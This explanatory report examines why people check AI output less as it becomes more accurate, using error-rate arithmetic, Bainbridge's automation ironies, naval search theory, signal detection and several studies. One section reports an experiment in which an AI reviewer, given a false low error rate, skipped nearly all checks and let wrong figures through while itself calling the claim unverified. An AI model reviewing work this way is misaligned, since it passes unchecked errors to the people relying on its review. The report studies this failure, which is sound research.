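# Why people check AI less as it becomes more accurate, and what the remaining errors cost

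## The problem and the quantities involved

People who use AI systems at work usually review the output for errors. A doctor reads a drafted reply before it goes to the patient, and a lawyer reads a drafted brief before filing it. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have worried that reviewers check a machine less when it is usually right, and so miss a larger share of its remaining mistakes. If so, when a machine becomes more accurate, the finished work improves less than the machine's output does, and in some conditions it could get worse.

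In a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, twenty primary care physicians each reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 online patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers looked at whether the physicians corrected them before "sending" the replies. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary of the study, reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average and that only one of the twenty addressed all four. Ninety per cent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

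The medical reference service epocrates reports that 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts went out unedited, and doctors probably sent some of these without reading them. In roughly another quarter of cases, the physician edited the draft but left the error in, so failure to read does not explain every missed error. The researchers set a single error rate for the simulation, so it cannot show whether the same physicians would have checked more carefully if more of the drafts had contained errors.

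### Bainbridge's ironies

The reviewer's problem is older than AI drafting. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in plants where a computer runs an industrial process and a human operator stands by for abnormal conditions. Bainbridge wrote a few years after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Investigators had found operator errors among the causes, and managers, designers and regulators called for removing operators from such systems altogether. Strauch's 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, counts Bainbridge's paper among the works that explained why removing them would make matters worse. Google Scholar listed 1,800 works citing her paper by late 2016.

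Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. The designer of an automated plant may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to eliminate him. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble in operation. Designers can also automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little support in doing them. Automation removes the easy parts of the job, which can make the difficult parts harder.

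Besides these leftover tasks, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use and a sense of what the process is doing at the moment. That sense takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has only been watching and must act quickly has minimal information to act on. A physician given a finished draft reply is in a somewhat similar position, because she has not gone through the patient's record to write it.

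Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to watching a system, which is the part of the operator's job that matters most here. She cited vigilance studies, in which people watch for rare signals, as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken, and Bainbridge expected operators to monitor a system poorly if it had worked without trouble for a long time. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

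Bainbridge's deeper objection is that the company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. Where the computer works faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was too poor for the job, it is unclear what he should judge them by. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She wrote that perhaps the final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

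The half-hour limit applies only loosely to people reviewing AI drafts. A plant operator watches instruments on which nothing happens, while the physicians in the simulation had a new draft and a new decision every time. Reviewers of documents can often take longer when they need to, and Bainbridge herself concluded that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. "Impossible" is also too strong for work that is easier to check than to do. A lawyer who could not have found the right precedent can still look up whether the precedent in the draft exists. Her objection holds where checking an answer properly means redoing the work, or where the reviewer could not do the work at all.

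The paper is also an argument and reports no experiment of its own. Bainbridge cited studies for the half-hour limit, but none for the claim that operators stop watching a machine that has long worked well, which is the claim this report depends on. Later researchers tested that claim in the laboratory.

### Error rate, detection rate and escaped errors

To ask whether a better machine leads to better work, one needs a few quantities and consistent names for them. The *error rate*, q, is the share of the AI's outputs that contain an error that matters, before anyone checks them. The *detection rate*, s, is the share of those errors that the human checker finds, and the *miss rate* is the rest, 1 − s. An *escaped error* is one that gets past the checker into use. The checker misses a fraction 1 − s of the errors, and the errors make up a fraction q of the outputs, so:

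escaped-error rate = q × (1 − s)

In the physicians' simulation, q was 4 out of 18, or about 22%, and the miss rate was about 67%. The product of the two is about 15%, the share of all replies that went out with an error.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, the reviewers cleared about 88% of the faulty ones. So software with nearly three times the error rate of the patient-message drafts left about half as many errors after review. The two cases differ too much in their reviewers, tasks and kinds of error to prove that people check inaccurate machines well and accurate ones badly. A garbled word is visible on the page, whereas an omission, as the same review points out, may be harder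 to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent.

This example uses invented round numbers to isolate the effect of the error rate. Suppose a model improves twice and its users check it less each time.

| AI error rate (q) | Detection rate (s) | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Caught | Escaped | Escaped-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 2% |
| 5% | 40% | 50 | 20 | 30 | 3% |
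| 1% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1% |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, users receive half as many errors but miss 60% of them instead of 20%, so the number they miss rises by half, from 20 to 30 per 1,000 outputs. When the error rate falls to 1%, users have stopped checking and miss every error. The finished work is still better than it was at the start, because it contains 10 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 20.

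There is a general limit behind this. Call the old model's error rate q₀ and its escaped-error rate E₀, and let the new model have error rate q₁ and detection rate s₁. The new escaped-error rate is q₁ × (1 − s₁). Nobody can miss more than all of the errors, so it can never be larger than q₁. If q₁ is at or below E₀, the new model therefore cannot let more errors through than the old one did, whatever happens to checking. A better model can let more errors through only while its error rate is above the old escaped-error rate. Within that range, it does so exactly when

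1 − s₁ > E₀ / q₁

With E₀ at 2%, as in the table, a new model with a 5% error rate does worse than the old one if users catch fewer than 60% of its errors. If its error rate is 3%, the threshold is one third. If its error rate is 2%, a user who approves everything unread does no worse than the careful user of the old model.

Put another way, more errors escape if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so a checker who misses 20% of errors can get at most five times worse, and fewer errors will always escape if the model's error rate falls by more than a factor of five. A checker who misses 5% can get twenty times worse. The physicians missed two thirds, so they could get only one and a half times worse. Any drafting system with an error rate below about 15% on those messages would have sent out fewer wrong replies than they did,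 even with no one reading its drafts. The range in which an improvement can backfire is widest where people have been checking well, in the places that have come to depend on the check.

The limit holds for errors of the same kind on the same tasks, but in actual use both can change. People give a better model harder work, which pushes q back up, and the errors that remain may be the most harmful ones. The identity also leaves out errors that reviewers introduce by changing correct outputs. *Team accuracy*, the accuracy of the final result after both the AI and the human have done their part, includes them. Finally, the identity gives a rate, so the number of escaped errors can rise even when each output is safer. If a model with a 1% escaped-error rate gets three times as much use as one with a 2% rate, 50% more errors escape.

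### What outsiders and users can observe

Outside experiments, usually only the errors that got past checking are visible, and only after someone finds them. Fortune (2026) reported on an audit that Topaz, who leads a team developing healthcare AI at Columbia University, ran with colleagues after a fabricated reference nearly fooled him. They checked 97 million citations in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found more than 4,000 fabricated references in nearly 3,000 papers, or about one citation in 24,000. Not all of the fabrications came from AI, though Topaz said that the rise went "vertical" in 2024.

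An audit like this measures roughly q × (1 − s), diluted by all the citations that involved no AI, and it cannot separate the two factors. It could give the same result if AI tools rarely invented references and authors never looked them up, or if the tools often invented references and authors caught nearly all of them.

Counts from the courts have the same weakness. Damien Charlotin, a research fellow at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of cases in which courts have addressed AI errors, many of them citations of decisions that do not exist. It lists more than 1,400 from the past three years, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. Charlotin says the count seemed to be growing exponentially until last fall and has since levelled off at around 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. Better models, more careful lawyers, or slower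 growth in the use of AI for filings could explain the plateau.

The user does not see q either. Users see only the errors they catch, which make up a share q × s of the outputs. That share is 8% in the table's first row, 2% in the second, and zero in the third. So the first improvement halved the model's errors, but the model would look four times as good to its users, even though more errors were getting through. Researchers call users *calibrated* when their belief about the AI's error rate matches the true rate, and say that they *over-trust* when they believe the rate is lower than it is. Users who estimate the error rate from the errors they catch will over-trust, and the less they check, the more they will do so. Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, told Scientific American that such users "don't ever get to the ground truth", and so have no reason to question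 the tool.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of this subject tend to confuse three claims about what happens as the AI becomes more accurate. The first is that people's *verification effort* (the time and attention they spend checking an output before using it) goes down. The second is that a larger share of the AI's errors escapes, so 1 − s goes up. The third is that more errors escape in total, so q × (1 − s) goes up.

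None of these follows from the others without further assumptions. Users may drop only the checks that never found anything, so that effort falls but the miss rate stays the same. The miss rate can also rise without a fall in effort, because rare errors are harder to notice and the errors a good model still makes may be subtler. In the table's last row, users check less and miss a larger share of errors than in the first, but the total falls. Checking less is not necessarily a mistake, because at a low enough error rate the effort of checking outweighs the harm from the errors it would prevent.

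Stein's *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay whose byline also credits three AI tools, shows how easily claims about how much people check merge with claims about how many errors get through. Stein writes that people working with reliable systems verify less and become less likely to detect a failure when it comes, and he locates the real risk in users who do not check rather than in systems that give wrong answers. But the risk is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors users miss. A user who never checks a model that is wrong once in ten thousand outputs lets fewer errors through than a diligent user of a model that is wrong once in ten. Scientific American's closing passage is more careful, saying that as AI improves, users "may" become less inclined to double-check it, which can keep them from seeing the errors that remain. This addresses effort and the share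 of errors missed but not the total, although a reader could easily come away thinking that the improvement had made things worse.

Researchers use two terms for behaviors that can lead to a low detection rate. *Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system less than its failures warrant, typically while busy with other tasks. *Automation bias* means following a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself, even when the advice is wrong.

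Alan Wagner of Pennsylvania State University, Colin Holbrook of the University of California, Merced, and their colleagues showed the difference in an experiment on simulated drone strikes. Participants classified images as showing civilians or enemy combatants and chose whether to fire a missile, and a robot then agreed or disagreed with each classification at random. Participants reversed their initial judgements in most cases where the robot disagreed. Inattention does not explain this, because they had already looked at the images and their initial judgements were mostly accurate.

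Researchers measure verification effort by recording what people do, such as how long they spend on an output or whether they open the source. To measure the miss rate, they also need to know where the errors were, so many experimenters plant them, as Biro and colleagues did in their four drafts. To show that more errors escape in total, researchers have to give comparable people the same task with a less accurate and a more accurate system, and count the errors that get through in each case. This last kind of evidence is the scarcest and the hardest to get, and people cite the other two kinds as if they settled whether more errors escape in total.

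## How much checking a given error rate justifies

Checking takes time and helps only when it finds an error. As an AI makes fewer errors, each minute of checking prevents less harm, so a sensible person who knows the AI's true error rate should check less. How much less depends on how long errors take to find and how much harm they do if nobody finds them. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works this out with a small mathematical model. Solomon Shalom Lijo, an independent researcher, released the preprint in October 2026 and prepared it with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude. Most of the mathematics is much older and comes from naval search.

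### Checking as a search

In 1946 Bernard Koopman wrote up the US Navy's studies of how to search for objects at sea. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) derives his basic law. An observer travels a path of length L through an area A and can see a strip of width W. If the path is divided into N short stretches and the target is in the area, each stretch has a chance of about WL/(NA) of revealing it. The observer follows no set pattern, so the stretches are independent, and the chance that all of them miss is (1 − WL/(NA))^N, which approaches exp(−WL/A) as N grows. The chance of detection is therefore 1 − exp(−WL/A). As the path gets longer, this chance approaches 1 but never reaches it, because the observer keeps crossing water he has already covered.

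Koopman (1956) uses the same idea in *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, treating separate glimpses in visual detection as essentially independent trials. His work also underlies rescue search planning, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains.

Lijo puts a draft in place of the sea and minutes in place of distance. If the draft contains an error, the chance that the checker finds it within V minutes is

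s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is 5 minutes, a checker finds 63% of errors within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15. Each further minute finds the same fraction of whatever remains, about 18%, so the yield of checking keeps shrinking.

### The checking threshold

Lijo measures every cost in minutes. Repairing an error that the checker finds costs R. An error that escapes costs c, which is larger than R, and which someone has to pay later. A checker who spends V minutes on a draft with error rate q faces an expected cost of

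V + q × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c]

Consider one more minute of checking after V minutes have gone by. The chance that the draft has an error and the checker has not found it yet is q × exp(−V/κ). The next minute finds roughly a fraction 1/κ of these errors, and each find saves c − R. The extra minute is worth spending as long as

q × exp(−V/κ) × (c − R) / κ > 1

At the very start V is zero, and the condition becomes q > κ/(c − R). The right-hand side is the *checking threshold*, q†, the error rate below which a check costs more than the errors it would prevent. Above the threshold, the checker should carry on until q × exp(−V/κ) has fallen to q†, which happens after

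V = κ × ln(q/q†)

minutes. Koopman had found the same pattern for a searcher who divides a fixed effort among several regions, where a region gets no effort at all unless the target is likely enough to be there. Lijo's problem is the case of a single region, and he credits Koopman (1957), in *The Theory of Search*, with the result.

The quantity that the checker reduces to q† is also the escaped-error rate. So a calibrated checker lets errors through at the rate q† whatever the AI's error rate is, until the AI is accurate enough that the checker doesn't check at all.

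In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, so an escaped error takes ten hours to fix. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. The last two columns of the table show the expected time per draft in minutes, excluding prompting and waiting.

| AI error rate (q) | Best checking time | Detection rate | Escaped-error rate | Cost with the best check | Cost with no check |
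|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% | 18.3 | 60 |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 83% | 0.85% | 14.4 | 30 |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% | 5.9 | 6 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% | 3 | 3 |

As the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the best checking time drops from twelve minutes to under one, and the detection rate drops from 92% to 15%. The number of escaped errors stays the same, because the miss rate grows tenfold as the error rate shrinks tenfold, and the total cost falls by two thirds. A researcher who measured only checking time or detection would wrongly conclude that the checker had become careless. At 1%, skipping the check would lose almost nothing, since checking saves only about four seconds per draft on average.

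So while its error rate stays above q†, a better AI makes the work faster but the finished work no more accurate. One way to reduce escaped errors in that range is to lower κ. If links to sources or automatic tests cut κ from 5 minutes to 2.5, q† halves to 0.42% and half as many errors escape. At a 10% error rate, the best check also shortens from about 12 minutes to 8, but at 1% it lengthens to about 2 minutes because faster checking makes more of it worthwhile.

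### The cost of over-trust

A checker acts on the error rate she believes in, and that may not be the true one. Suppose she believes that it is q/m when it is really q, so that m is the factor by which she over-trusts. As long as she still checks at all, she stops κ × ln(m) minutes too early and lets through m × q† errors instead of q†. Each extra escaped error costs c − R, and q† × (c − R) equals κ, so the extra errors cost κ × (m − 1). Subtracting the time she saved gives her loss per draft:

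κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

If an AI has a true error rate of 10% but a checker believes it is 1%, she checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of her drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. She works about 12 minutes faster per draft, but once the extra errors are included, she loses 33.5 minutes per draft. A checker who makes the opposite mistake, believing that a 1% error rate is 10%, wastes only 7 minutes. Small misjudgements lose little time. For example, over-trusting by a factor of two loses about a minute and a half.

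For over-trusting users who still check, the escaped-error rate is m × q†, which does not include the AI's error rate. With the other quantities fixed, a more accurate AI can therefore lead to more escaped errors only if users' over-trust grows as the AI improves. Whether over-trust grows depends on what people learn about the AI from using it.

The formulas can also be used in reverse, to infer from people's checking how much an error matters to them. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, 22% of the drafts contained errors, and about 15% of all replies still contained errors after the physicians' review. If the physicians were calibrated and checked as much as was worthwhile, 15% would be their threshold, and an escaped error would have been worse for them than a caught one by less than seven times κ. If finding an error takes one minute, a wrong reply to a patient would be less than seven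 minutes worse than a corrected one, which few physicians would defend. They may have believed the error rate was far lower than 22%, or errors may have had almost no consequences for them because the replies went to nobody. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and Lijo raises the same difficulty about a study in which consultants using GPT-4 worked faster and were more often wrong. To tell over-trust from low stakes, an experimenter would have to vary the stakes or tell people the true error rate.

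Outside an experiment, nobody tells people the true error rate, and Lijo calculates how much auditing it takes to show that the rate is below the threshold. Someone who audits k drafts and finds no errors can claim at most, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below roughly 3/k. Showing that it is below 0.85% takes 352 consecutive error-free drafts, all on the same kind of task. Under the same search law, an audit that catches 95% of errors takes 15 minutes, so 352 audits take 88 hours. An individual deciding whether to stop reading drafts will rarely have done anything close to that much auditing, though an organisation with many users could.

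### How much depends on the assumptions

Koopman's law suits an observer who wanders over open water. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, noted that its assumption was fairly realistic in many military applications but had definite drawbacks in others. The law may also fit proofreading poorly, because people usually read a draft in order, or may look first where they expect trouble.

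Lijo tested two changes to his assumptions. First, he replaced the exponential law with Weibull curves, in which the chance of finding an error in the next minute can rise or fall as the search goes on. With these curves, the best checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the calibrated checker's escaped-error rate changes as the AI improves. The result on over-trust still holds. In all twelve comparisons, the over-trusting checker was at least as fast as the calibrated one and let through at least as many errors, and in eleven she was strictly faster and let through strictly more. Lijo also proves, for any detection curve, the weaker result that someone who believes errors are rarer never has reason to check longer.

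Second, he let the checker stop as soon as she finds an error, whereas in the basic model she reads for the full V minutes. The escaped-error rate is then 0.60% when the AI's error rate is 30%, 0.77% when it is 10% and 0.84% when it is 2%. So slightly more errors escape with the better AI, even with a calibrated checker. In this version, every draft in which the checker finds no error has the same chance, q†, of being wrong. A worse AI leaves fewer such drafts because the checker finds and repairs errors in more of its drafts, and Lijo assumes that repaired drafts are sound. The effect is small and comes as much from that assumption as from the checking itself.

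A third assumption, which Lijo did not vary in this way, is that κ stays the same at every error rate, so the last errors are as easy to find as the first. This assumption matters more for an AI that is getting better. If a better AI removes the obvious mistakes and leaves the subtle ones, κ rises. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 5% and κ doubles from 5 minutes to 10. The threshold doubles to 1.7%, and a calibrated checker who reasons perfectly lets through twice as many errors as before. She is worse off with the more accurate AI, because her expected loss per draft rises from 18.3 minutes to 21.3.

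### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model, using AI systems as reviewers. They checked a short brief giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. Lijo took the figures from company filings that appeared after the AI models' training data had been collected, so the reviewer could not know them in advance. Each version of the brief contained either no error or one wrong figure that he had planted, such as a number from the wrong period or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything in the brief.

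In the prompt, Lijo counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 600. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and saved time on average when the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. The theory predicts that checking increases gradually with the error rate. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it did check more as the rate rose, but in 96% of 120 reviews it made either all nine lookups or none. At a 2% error rate it checked nothing in three quarters of the reviews, at 5% it checked every line in just over half, and at 10% and above it always checked every line.

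This was not quite the best policy, even with the times given in the prompt. In a separate test, a single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors because the reviewer picked the faulty line more often than chance. At a 5% error rate, one lookup takes 3 minutes and saves about 10, while the full check takes 27 and saves 30. The reviewer lost roughly four minutes per draft by not using the single lookup.

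To produce over-trust, Lijo gave the reviewer 40 drafts with an error rate of 30% and told it that the rate was 3%. It looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When he told it the true rate for the same drafts, it always checked, and no wrong figure got through. By the time values in the prompt, over-trust saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped, because in 26 of 40 reviews the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

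The errors escaped because the reviewer did not look. All 20 times it opened a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. The experiment therefore cleanly demonstrates the effort channel, but it could not test the prediction that escaped errors stay at q†, because the search ended after nine lookups and nothing escaped when the reviewer made all nine. Checking whether a cited case exists is similar, because one search settles it. When a check can be complete, the escaped-error rate of someone who checks falls to zero, so there is no floor at q†.

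Lijo says that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. It used one AI model with its costs written into its instructions, and much of what he observed was the model doing the calculation it had been given. People seldom know the error rate or the cost of an error as a number, and they get tired, which the model did not. The design also had no planted errors at the 2% rate and only one at 5%, so it can't show whether a checker notices errors when they are rare.

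Claude Haiku 5.5, the smaller model that wrote the drafts, made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. If the briefs are treated as independent, its error rate is below about 2.1% with 95% confidence, well under the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worthwhile. A reviewer that Lijo had told nothing about the drafter checked every line of 20 drafts without planted errors and corrected nothing. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone and took 3.2 times as long.

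### When the checker bears only part of the cost

In Lijo's model the checker counts the full loss from every escaped error, though he notes that the loss often falls on someone else. Suppose an escaped error still wastes 600 minutes in total, but the worker who let it through loses only 60. The client, her colleagues or her employer lose the other 540. She still does the repairs herself. Her own threshold for checking is then 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, instead of 0.85%.

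So when the AI makes errors in 10% of its drafts, checking is not worth her while. Counting everyone's time, the best check would take 12.3 minutes and reduce the expected total time lost per draft from 60 minutes to 18.3. If her share of the time lost to an error fell to 15 minutes, the error rate would have to exceed 100% to make checking worth her while, so she would never check. If her share were below 10 minutes, she would lose more time by finding an error than by letting it go.

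She behaves exactly like a worker who bears the whole cost but over-trusts the AI by a factor of about twelve, so an observer who knew only how long she checked and what she missed could not tell which of the two she was. The two need different remedies, because telling an over-trusting worker the true error rate would make her check more, but this worker already knows it.

When the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 10%, the worker stops spending 3.5 minutes on checking, and the escaped-error rate stays at 10%. Below 10% she checks nothing, so every further improvement in the AI carries over fully to the finished work. Compared with the best amount of checking for everyone combined, her not checking loses them a total of 42 minutes per draft at a 10% error rate, 16 minutes at 5% and a few seconds at 1%. The conflict of interest therefore does the most damage when the AI is accurate enough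 that she has no reason to check, but still makes enough errors that the people who depend on her would benefit if she did.

### How a better AI can leave the institution worse off

In Lijo's model, the worker already uses the AI and decides only how long to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) also models the choice of whether to use it. The worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to the AI and accept the result, or delegate it and check. If she finds an error, she redoes the task by hand, and may get it wrong herself. Workers differ in *verification reliability*, which is how likely they are to catch an error with a given amount of checking effort, and *execution efficiency*, which is how little effort they need to do the task by hand.

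The worker weighs how much she gains from success, how much she loses from failure and how much effort she spends, and picks the option with the best total. The institution makes the same calculation with its own values. Huang and colleagues assume that the institution gives the outcome more weight, relative to her effort, than she does.

In this model the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of her work that she delegates, so if delegating one task of a given kind is worthwhile, delegating all of them is. A small change in the AI or in her own abilities can therefore switch her from one way of working to another. A worker who is poor at checking switches from manual work to unchecked delegation, while one who is good at it switches to delegation with checking.

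The paper's main illustration shows how this can hurt the institution. The worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand, and the AI gets 65% right. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which counts only 0.3 of each unit of her effort. An efficient worker who spends one unit of effort on a task by hand, and who cannot spot the AI's mistakes, would save that unit by delegating. But delegating would also lower her chance of success by ten percentage points, an expected loss of 1.4 units to her, so she works by hand.

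Now the AI's accuracy improves to 70%. Delegating lowers her chance of success by only five points, which loses her 0.7 units, and still saves her one unit of effort, so she delegates everything. The AI's improvement therefore reduces the share of tasks she gets right from 75% to 70%. The institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2 units, below the 6.4 minimum for a worker to count as qualified in the illustration. She knows exactly how accurate the AI is and judges her own interests correctly.

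This worker switches to unchecked delegation when the AI's accuracy reaches about 67.9%. The institution would want her to switch only at about 73.8%, where the effort saved, as the institution values it, makes up for the lost accuracy. Between these two figures, the institution would be better off if the AI were less accurate. The loss is temporary if the AI keeps improving. Once the AI is as accurate as the worker, unchecked delegation cannot lower her success rate, consistent with the general limit that an AI cannot let through more errors than it makes.

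Making a worker slightly better at checking can also harm the institution, because she may find it worthwhile to start delegating to AI before she checks well enough for the institution to gain. Once her checking is reliable enough, the institution always gains, so the harm occurs at intermediate levels of reliability.

These results depend on a conflict of interest between the worker and the institution. If both valued success, failure and effort alike, access to an AI could not reduce the institution's payoff, because it only adds options to what the worker could already do. Changing the worker's incentives may therefore help. In the illustration, paying workers directly for checking, where the institution can observe it, shrinks the range of abilities in which the institution loses. Giving workers a fixed part of the institution's benefit from success has mixed results, because the institution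 gives up value on every worker but only some change how they work. The institution can lose even when workers judge the AI correctly, but misjudgement adds to the loss. When Huang and colleagues let workers believe that the AI was right 70% of the time instead of 65%, the range in which the institution lost grew.

The finding that workers switch abruptly to delegating is less secure than the finding that the institution loses. The abrupt switch depends on the straight-line payoff. When Huang and colleagues add a small cost that rises faster as the worker delegates more, some workers delegate part of their work and the change becomes gradual. Varying the difficulty of tasks also blurs the boundaries. The range of abilities in which the institution loses remains under both changes. Even if each worker switched suddenly, an institution with many workers might see only a gradual drift, because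 they would switch at different points.

Huang and colleagues describe their analysis as structural, not empirical, but they do fit it to one clinician from a dataset on reading chest X-rays. Out of 38 cases, the clinician got 17 entirely right alone, the AI got 14, and the clinician with the AI got 15. On the fitted values, the clinician's best choice is to work without the AI. But the clinician got only two more cases right alone than with the AI, and the researchers had left out cases in which the clinician went against a correct answer from the AI, because their model doesn't include that kind of mistake. They offer the exercise as an example of how to fit the model to real data, and it cannot show how often workers make the harmful switch.

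## Why rare errors are harder to notice

In Lijo's model, a checker misses an error only if she stops before reaching it. But a checker can also read a faulty sentence and decide it is fine. How often she does so depends on how clearly errors stand out and how often she expects them. When an AI makes fewer errors, a passage that looks wrong is more likely to be correct, so even a checker who weighs the evidence perfectly should dismiss more of her doubts.

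### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists describe this with signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell errors from correct work from how readily they report an error. Suppose each output leaves the checker with some amount of suspicion, x. For correct outputs, x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For faulty outputs, it follows a bell curve of the same width with a higher mean. The distance between the two means is the *sensitivity*, d′ ("d-prime"). If d′ is 0, faulty outputs look exactly like correct ones, and if it is 4, the curves hardly overlap.

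The checker flags an output when her suspicion exceeds a certain level, called her *criterion*. Flagging a correct output is a *false alarm*. If she raises her criterion, she makes fewer false alarms but misses more errors. Only a higher d′ can reduce both. Researchers calculate d′ as z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve.

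To find the best criterion, compare the heights of the two curves at x. The faulty curve is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as high as the correct one. Faulty outputs make up a share q of the total, so an output with suspicion x is more likely to be faulty than correct when this ratio is greater than (1 − q)/q. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the checker should flag the output exactly then, which means when

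x > d′/2 + ln((1 − q)/q) / d′

When half the outputs are faulty, the logarithm is zero and the best criterion lies halfway between the two means. The best criterion rises as errors become rarer. For an ideal checker with a d′ of 2, the results are as follows.

| AI error rate (q) | Best criterion | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Escaped-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% | 7.9% |
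| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% | 0.9% |

This checker reads every output with the same attention and is equally good at telling errors from correct work in all three rows. At a 1% error rate, 1,000 outputs contain 10 errors, and she catches one. If she had kept her criterion at 1, she would have caught eight but also flagged about 157 correct outputs.

Her escaped-error rate falls overall as the AI improves, but not at every step. If the AI's error rate dropped from 50% to 35%, her escaped-error rate would rise slightly, from 7.9% to 8.6%. She would still make fewer mistakes in total because her false alarms would fall by more than her escaped errors rose.

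The figures depend heavily on the assumption that a miss is as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were 99 times as bad, the best criterion at a 1% error rate would go back to 1, and she would miss 16% of errors, as she does when half the outputs are faulty.

### Searching for rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% of displays did, even though they could look at each display for as long as they liked. Misses still fell from 3.5% of displays to 0.3%, because targets became fifty times rarer while the miss rate rose only about fourfold.

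Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep answering "no target" start to answer more quickly and give up the search too soon. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, proposed instead that people often see the target, but only after pressing the "absent" key. They repeated the experiment with twenty young adults, who each searched 1,400 displays for a tool. Half of them could press a key during the next display to reverse their last answer.

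| Displays with a tool | Misses, no correction allowed | False alarms, no correction allowed | Misses, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

The prevalence effect reappeared when people had no correction key. When they had one, the miss rate did not differ significantly between the blocks, and 94% of the corrections were of misses. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not influence errors when people can correct themselves. Their data do not support so strong a conclusion, because the miss rate with corrections still more than doubled between the first and last rows, and ten people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

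Applying the formula for d′ to the average rates of the group without the key gives about 3.7 in every row. So these people could distinguish tools from other objects equally well throughout, and only their readiness to answer "present" changed. An ideal observer with a d′ of 3.7 who treated misses and false alarms as equally bad would miss about 3%, 10% and 21% of the tools, so most of the increase in misses would happen even with perfect use of the evidence. But Fleck and Mitroff had told their participants that missing a tool was the worse mistake, so a good observer should have missed fewer than that.

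Wolfe and his colleagues tested whether people miss rare targets because they answer too fast. They gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, but miss rates stayed relatively high. Fleck and Mitroff replied that keeping track of one's own speed is a second task, and that people may have waited before starting to search. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven changes, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

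Wolfe and Van Wert put targets in 98% of simulated baggage scans (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2010, *The Limits of Visual Inspection*). If people miss rare targets because they hurry through the frequent answer, they should also have hurried when the frequent answer was "present". Participants made more false alarms, as expected if they had lowered their criterion for answering "present", but their "present" answers did not get faster.

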